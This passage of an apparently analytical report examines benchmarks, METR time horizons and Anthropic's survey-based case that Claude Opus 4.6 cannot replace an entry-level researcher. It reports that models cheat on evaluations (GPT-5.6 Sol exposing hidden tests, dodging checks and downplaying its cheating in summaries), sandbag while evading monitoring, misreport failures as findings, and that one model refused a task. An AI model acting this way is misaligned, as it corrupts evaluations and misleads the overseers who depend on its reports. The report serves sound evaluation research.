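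The eight tasks include choosing data for training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret, but they published one task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small model on the selection. All nine languages count equally towards the score, though the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the rest and which of these questions to investigate with the next few hours of chip time.

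For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had experience related to the tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

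The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the chip time the model needs to reach it. The two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If the expert's run ends with the worse score after 40 hours of chip time and the model first reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

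Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in a little over 17 hours. The interval is wide mainly because results varied enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 was scored on only seven because it refused to do the eighth. A different set of tasks could change the multiplier a good deal, and so could a different set of experts, since each task had only three on average. But the comparison put the models at a disadvantage by setting their average run against the best human attempt.

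The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final solutions doubles about every 14.6 months, and its growth has not accelerated in the same way. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a tiny gain, so a model whose final score is only slightly higher could have passed the expert's final score in half the time.

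The models also did not win by inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The best solutions mostly combined known techniques. The human experts did not invent new methods either, so the tasks may not have required any. The experts were better at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

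TasteVal adds direct evidence about a part of research that most suites either omit or mix with coding. It does not cover what *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls strategic taste, which is the ability to choose what to research rather than how to research it. Models look weaker at this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people later published in four areas of computer science, and the agents fall well short of the human communities. They are better at finding the broad directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursue. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50%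 for guessing, so even a model with a researcher's taste would score well below 100%.

Both tests score models against human choices, so a model that made better choices than the research community would lose points for them. A low score on either test is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a low score on a task with a measurable result.

### What makes scores too low

Errors that lower a score are more dangerous for a rule-out argument than errors that raise it, because they make a model look further from the threshold than it is.

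Weak elicitation is the most common cause. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled when it ran in different agent software. Giving a model more time to think can also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, although the uncertainty range included no gain. The model began writing down numerical predictions and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment.

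Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), another suite of AI research problems, agents averaged about 31 points, but the best of three runs scored 80. A developer that can easily check which solution is best can run the model three times and keep that one. Otherwise, the average is closer to what the developer would get.

Unequal spending also limits the comparison. On TasteVal, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a run by a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. With the expert's budget, the model could have made about 30 attempts or spent far longer thinking about each experiment.

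A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly and found that its accuracy did not fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's successor, Astra, could underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring in adversarial tests. An evaluator who relies on monitoring the model's reasoning might therefore not notice if Astra sandbagged, though these tests do not show that it does so of its own accord.

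### What makes scores too high

A model can score higher on a task if its training data contained the solution, because it may be remembering the answer rather than working it out. This risk grows with a benchmark's age, and *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) notes that PaperBench and similar tests rest largely on papers from around 2024. OpenAI added recent competitions to MLE-bench. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them private, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair and the scoring is sound.

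A model can also exploit the scoring, for example by copying the test answers or tampering with the timer. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the validation data, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 searched the logs for cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked every case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the leading models' final submissions. However, Jaffe and Sherburn did not describe manually checking the submissions it passed, and some of the runs Opus 5.5 audited were its own.

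Cheating can be hard to spot. The UK's AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, the model sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it anticipated, and it often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work. METR estimated the same model's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can complete, but detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result a robust measurement.

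Evaluators also have to decide how to score the cheating they catch. Counting it as success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as failure can understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

Finally, test tasks have a clear goal and quick feedback, while a researcher often has to work out what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts had worked with the scoring visible, so they might also have done worse on the messy versions. Still, a model's 12% advantage over experts on the original tasks is a poor guide to which would do better on messier work.

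### From low scores to saturation

Developers could once use a low score on research-engineering tasks to argue that a model could not replace AI researchers. A model that could replace them would surely be able to fix their bugs and speed up their training scripts. If a model failed at these tasks despite serious efforts to elicit its best performance, the developer did not have to test it on the rest of the job.

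A failed test is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold when elicitation is poor. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 20% chance of having reached the threshold. A model at the threshold would pass her test suite 95% of the time, and a model below it only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has reached the threshold drops to about 1.4%, so the failure is strong evidence that it has not. But if her elicitation is so poor that even a model at the threshold would fail half the time, the same failure lowers the chance only to about 12%.

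A few years later, models below the threshold pass the suite 90% of the time. When the new model passes, the evaluator's estimate of the chance that it has reached the threshold rises only from 20% to 21%. She can no longer argue that the model lacks a necessary skill, but she has no evidence that it has the other skills the job requires. Passing a saturated suite therefore supports neither the conclusion that a model has reached the threshold nor the conclusion that it hasn't.

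Harder tasks solve only part of this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal so that the best possible scores are far above those of human experts. It can therefore continue for some time to show which models are better at choosing experiments. But Opus 5.5 has already beaten the expert baseline, so TasteVal can no longer support the argument that this model falls short of researchers at that skill. A new rule-out argument would need a skill that researchers have and the model lacks. Choosing what to study is a candidate, but tests of it can so far only measure agreement with people.

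## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and benchmarks saturate. METR designed the time horizon to avoid both problems by placing tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work unaided. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a model with a two-hour horizon might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

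### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

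METR timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of these tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one very slow success raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the times for the other 21 tasks.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and METR scored each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set the pass mark at a human level. On RE-Bench, for example, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

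Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls with length. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with logarithms, as P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If t equals h, then P is one half. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by rearranging:

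horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/k)

### What a 16-hour horizon implies

Take an invented model with h = 16 hours and k = 1. Its 80% horizon is 16 × 0.25, or 4 hours.

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1.8 hours | 90% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |
| 160 hours | 9% |

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. Someone who gave this model eleven month-long projects could expect one to succeed, but would have to check all eleven to find out which. To be 99% sure of success, they would have to limit the model to tasks of about ten minutes.

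Real models have had curves of roughly this shape. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of four corresponds to k = 1, and a factor of six to a k of about 0.77. If k were 0.77, the invented model's 80% horizon would be under three hours, but its chance of completing the 160-hour task would rise to about 15%.

The predicted success rate on the longest tasks depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model that has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work a task contains, so that its success rate halves with each additional 16 hours. That model would complete 84% of four-hour tasks, close to the logistic curve's 80%. But a 160-hour task contains ten half-lives, so the model's chance of completing it would be 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in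 11 on the logistic curve. Only results on very long tasks could show which curve is more accurate.

A second try may not fix a failure, even at a task length where the model succeeds 50% of the time, because it may fail some tasks on every run. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repeated runs would help.

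### The trend and its revisions

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast. The models improved partly because they got better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs by the later model o1.

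In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The estimated doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period starting in 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period starting in 2024 fell from 109 to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The models were the same, so these changes came mainly from the new mix of tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR concluded that it needed to define more carefully which tasks the suite should represent.

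Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several other measures of AI capabilities also began to grow faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them largely on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

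In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

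Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month doubling trend to a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach one month about seven months later, in mid-2027.

### Recent estimates

| Model | Estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
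| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 hours | None given |
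| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | None given |

The intervals widened in early 2026 because the suite had few tasks left that the models could not do. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR can bracket a model's ability only if the suite contains both tasks it can solve and tasks it cannot. If a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500.

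Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable, so the Mythos Preview estimate is only a lower bound.

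Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she expected it to exceed 100 hours if anyone could still measure it.

### How cheating changes the estimate

The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same set of runs. In one task, METR (2026) found that Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software.

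A simplified case shows why the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. With k = 1 and no other data, the estimated horizons would be 8.6, 20 and 47 hours, respectively.

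METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours and may understate its ability. Discarding the cheating runs seems fairer, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR believes the wording of the instructions and the agent software's prompts can also change how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different horizons for the same model from the same tasks.

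METR had no robust estimate of Sol's time horizon, but it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI R&D and was below OpenAI's Critical level. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That is reasonable evidence about an ordinary release, but an argument from the trend would fail for a model well above the trend, which is the case an evaluator most needs to catch.

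### Disputed human times

METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. When it did time people, it used only successful attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises the objection that this may understate what models can do. If two people finish a task in five hours and two others give up after ten, METR records five hours, although a typical person would need longer. On the longer tasks in the original study, only about half of the human attempts succeeded.

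ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's estimates of human time were all too high or all too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could mean the true trend is different.

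METR thinks its measurements of how long tasks take humans are probably too high, because the people it hires do not know the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own coding problems, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to one to three hours of work by someone who already knows the code.

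METR has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because a suite of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler's results support this. But this helps little with setting a threshold, which would depend on the horizon itself. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon would put the date of crossing the threshold more than four months too early or too late.

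Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' time horizons passed through the 2 to 30 minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the models may have improved less over that period than the doublings suggest.

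### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have success criteria that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

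That counters the claim that progress is limited to the tidiest tasks, but even the messy tasks in the suite were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is very large in practice. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside the companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

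These ratios compare company data with an extrapolation, not with horizons that METR measured. Naam also considers the objections that the index may be a poor basis for conversion and that some real requests may be impossible, which would lower the companies' figures. Even so, the ratios are large enough that it is unsafe to assume a horizon measured on a suite of tidy tasks will apply to a developer's daily research.

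METR has responded by testing more work that requires judgement. In one task from its November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-creator of CORE-Bench, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move to such tasks and was not surprised by the results, as Newsroom America reports.

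Models can complete far longer projects when progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. According to the same report, they are much weaker at strategic judgement.

A model's measured horizon also depends on the subjects the tasks cover. In follow-up work outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A software-heavy suite suits AI R&D better than it suits most jobs, but it is still a narrow sample of research. In the original suite, only the seven RE-Bench tasks were machine-learning research engineering, and METR assigned each a length of eight hours.

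### A horizon as a threshold

A safety policy could set its automation threshold at a particular time horizon. It would have to specify a task length, a success rate and a set of tasks. Outsiders could measure a model's horizon without the developer's internal records, and the trend would give some warning of when a model was likely to cross the threshold.

One candidate for the length is a month of work, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues used in their forecasts. They reasoned that new employees begin to produce value after roughly a month, so a model with this horizon might be able to learn a project's context as an employee does. But METR's scale measures how long tasks take people without that context. If the gap between contractors and maintainers held for research, a month of an experienced employee's work would correspond to between 835 and 3,000 hours on METR's scale.

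Length may also be a poor measure of difficulty for longer tasks. Cotra observes that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, but several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. A threshold of 167 hours would then be too high. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

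The choice of success rate has as much effect as the choice of length. A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours completes 167-hour tasks half the time. With k = 1, it would need a 50% horizon of 668 hours to complete them 80% of the time, and about 3,170 hours to complete them 95% of the time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, requiring 80% instead of 50% would delay the crossing by about seven months, and requiring 95% would delay it by about fifteen.

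The appropriate success rate depends on how easily someone can check the work. For chip programming, where a developer can keep the best of several tries, 30% may be enough. When a model decides what to study over the next six months, it may be a long time before anyone finds out whether it chose well. A single horizon averaged over both kinds of work would hide the model's weakness at the second kind.

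A suite that could measure such a threshold would also be expensive. To time five people on each of twenty 167-hour tasks, METR would need 16,700 hours of skilled work, more than six times the total in the original study, and some of those people would fail. Estimating the times instead would cost much less but would reopen the dispute over human times.

Without enough long tasks, the confidence interval is wide, and whether a developer has to add safeguards depends on which end of the interval its policy uses. Suppose a policy had required safeguards at a 50% horizon of 40 hours when METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer that acted only once the whole interval was above 40 hours would have done nothing, while one that had to act unless the whole interval was below 40 hours would have added safeguards in February 2026, nine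 months before METR's update put leading models at about a working week.

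## Replacing an entry-level researcher

Time horizons measure performance on tasks, but a junior AI researcher's job includes work that hardly anyone writes down as a task, such as noticing when a result looks wrong, remembering what the team tried last month and asking for help before wasting a week. Substitution, where a model does the whole job, is therefore harder to measure than success on a test. The best-documented attempt to measure it is probably Anthropic's, which in February 2026 tried to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher.

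It is hard to judge whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher, partly because "replace" can mean different things. It can mean that the model can do most of her tasks, that it can do her whole job with no more supervision than she gets, or that it is worth its price. A model can meet one of these standards but not another.

### Four hard cases

A model might do 95% of a junior researcher's tasks well but be unable to tell when an experiment has failed. It would then report bad results as confidently as good ones. If one in five of its experiments fails without an error message, a conclusion that depends on three of them has only a 51% chance that all three are sound (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A colleague would have to check every experiment to find the bad ones, which may use up most of the time the model saved. The model can do nearly all of a junior researcher's tasks, but a team that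 relied on its results without checking them could be worse off than a team without it.

Real models make this kind of mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

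A model that does everything a junior researcher does, but takes up an hour of a senior researcher's day, is harder to classify. Its work would rate a 4 out of 5 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, meaning that AI leads and a person corrects and approves. Strictly, the model has replaced nobody, because it cannot work alone. But juniors can't work alone either, so if a new employee also needs an hour a day, the model has matched her.

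The hour of supervision matters more when a company runs many copies. A senior researcher who did nothing else could supervise eight of them, so a thousand copies would need 125 full-time supervisors. The company would have far more research labour than before, but it could not keep adding more without hiring people.

Suppose a model matches a junior researcher in every way but costs twenty times as much. Almost no employer would choose the model, but that could change quickly. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in September that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the model would cost five times as much as the researcher after six or seven months, and the same after fourteen. The estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it may not hold for a whole job. Still, a threshold with a price condition might give only a few months less warning than one without.

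A company may also pay a high price to get the work sooner. At OpenAI, the model output used by the researcher at the 90th percentile of usage would cost an outside customer more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days.

The job also changes once models take over parts of it. A junior researcher who used to code four days a week and spend the fifth deciding what to try may now spend nearly the whole week deciding what to try and checking the model's work. A model that writes all the code does 80% of her old job but almost none of her current one. If evaluators always compare models with current employees, models could take over everything juniors did in 2024 without ever being counted as replacing one.

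Evaluators could avoid this by comparing models with a job description from a fixed date, but that description would become outdated. For example, Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate with each other in other ways. A model could then fail at a part of the old job that no longer matters.

Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold was the full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. It did not specify how much the automation could cost, how much human supervision was allowed, or which date's version of the job counted, so whoever applied the threshold had to judge these points themselves.

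### What Anthropic found for Opus 4.6

Anthropic began by testing Opus 4.6 on software and research tasks. The model solved an average of 21 of the 45 problems in the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It scored at or near the ceiling on most tasks in an internal suite on improving machine-learning code and training small models. A second internal suite used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so equivalence was not ruled out.

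Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be close to matching entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear criteria for success. It also admitted that it was getting harder to show with concrete evaluations how far the model was from full automation.

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical employees whether better tooling could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an L4 at the company). It deliberately included people who maintained infrastructure as well as researchers. Some of their experience was with versions of the model that Anthropic had not finished training.

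Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff believed the model met the threshold. They found that it could not manage itself through a week-long, ambiguous task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but thought it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was poor at revising a plan in light of new information. These comments are more informative than the vote, and they offer plausible reasons why a model might pass the tests and still be unable to do the job.

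Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### The argument and METR's objections

Anthropic did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to four premises:

1. If a model could fully automate AI R&D, modest tooling could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.
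2. Opus 4.6 could not become such a replacement.
3. AI R&D is a good early proxy for other dangerous fields, so a model that cannot automate AI R&D cannot automate research in those fields either.
4. If a model cannot fully automate research in any of these fields, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

Together these imply that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In May 2026, METR published two reviews of the argument. One covered Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The later version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. METR found no critical issues, meaning none severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion.

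METR did not object to the first premise. It is plausible, since a company whose models could do all its research could presumably give them a junior researcher's share. The main doubt is whether automated research would resemble human research. Models might advance AI by running enormous numbers of cheap experiments while remaining poor at managing their own work, as a junior researcher must.

Most of the objections concerned the survey, which was the main evidence for the claim that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level (L4) researcher. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an L4, they would all have chosen that option. Anthropic could then have reported, accurately, that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though everyone thought there was a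 substantial chance that it did. METR graded this problem as significant and recommended either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 respondents at random and none had disagreed, up to about 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A survey of 160 people would have narrowed that range, but the same answer options still could not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

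Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

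Following up with only these five also corrects mistakes in only one direction. Employees who answered "likely" because they had imagined too easy a threshold got a chance to reconsider, but those who answered "unlikely" because they had imagined too hard a threshold did not.

One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered. It called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the later one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One answer hardly changes the balance of opinion, but "none of the participants" is a much stronger claim than the data supported.

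The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safeguards at issue, and told employees at the top of the form that the survey was a main input in ruling those safeguards in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that a drop-in L4 would have and "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor, though both would tend to make the model look less capable.

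The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a related concern soon after the model's release, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He called the evidence flimsy and noted that only 11 of the 16 employees surveyed had given a clear signal at first. He also saw a clear potential for groupthink and social or professional pressure, since Anthropic was asking its own staff about its own model.

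A neutral survey with finer answer options would still have had a more basic problem. METR's earlier experiments on developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how well it might perform with better tooling, which the survey required them to do.

METR thought the third premise was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic had called AI R&D its early proxy because it understood that field best. That does not show that models will automate AI research before other research, such as research on cyberattacks. METR suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields, or running trials to measure how much models help people in each field. It graded the missing argument as a significant gap.

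The objection to the fourth premise seems the most serious, because Anthropic could not have answered it with any survey about replacing junior researchers. METR argued that even if people kept control of the overall direction, AI that did the rest of the work could massively accelerate progress and bring the same dangers. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. But Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with automation, and its only direct evidence against a dramatic acceleration was the trend in which it had low confidence.

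### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the published risk report had been its only evidence. Other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in the key fields, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

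Anthropic had privately given METR further information, including an analysis of how staff used the model, results on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this information meaningful but not sufficient by itself. The conditions for sharing it allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but Anthropic did not do so or ask for redactions.

The evidence from public use is quite strong, because many people had an incentive to automate research with Opus 4.6 and would have publicized any success. But this evidence is available only after a release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide in February whether the model needed more safeguards, and it cannot help with a model that a company keeps for internal use. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

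METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of change, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on different inputs to AI research. These would provide evidence about acceleration, which the survey largely missed.

### Cotra's removal test

Another way to define substitution is by how much progress would slow without the people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI R&D as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and has since set out three milestones that do not depend on it.

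A field reaches adequacy when machines can make any progress without people. Farming has not reached it, because the machines can't run on their own. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but without people they would fall by 100%. A field reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase productivity, as in chess, where a human partner now only uses up resources.

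Let *P* be the present rate of progress, *A* the rate with AI but no technical staff, and *H* the rate with staff but no AI. Then the definitions are:

- adequacy: *A* > 0
- parity: *A* > *H*
- removal test: *A* > 0.75*P*
- supremacy: *A* > *P*

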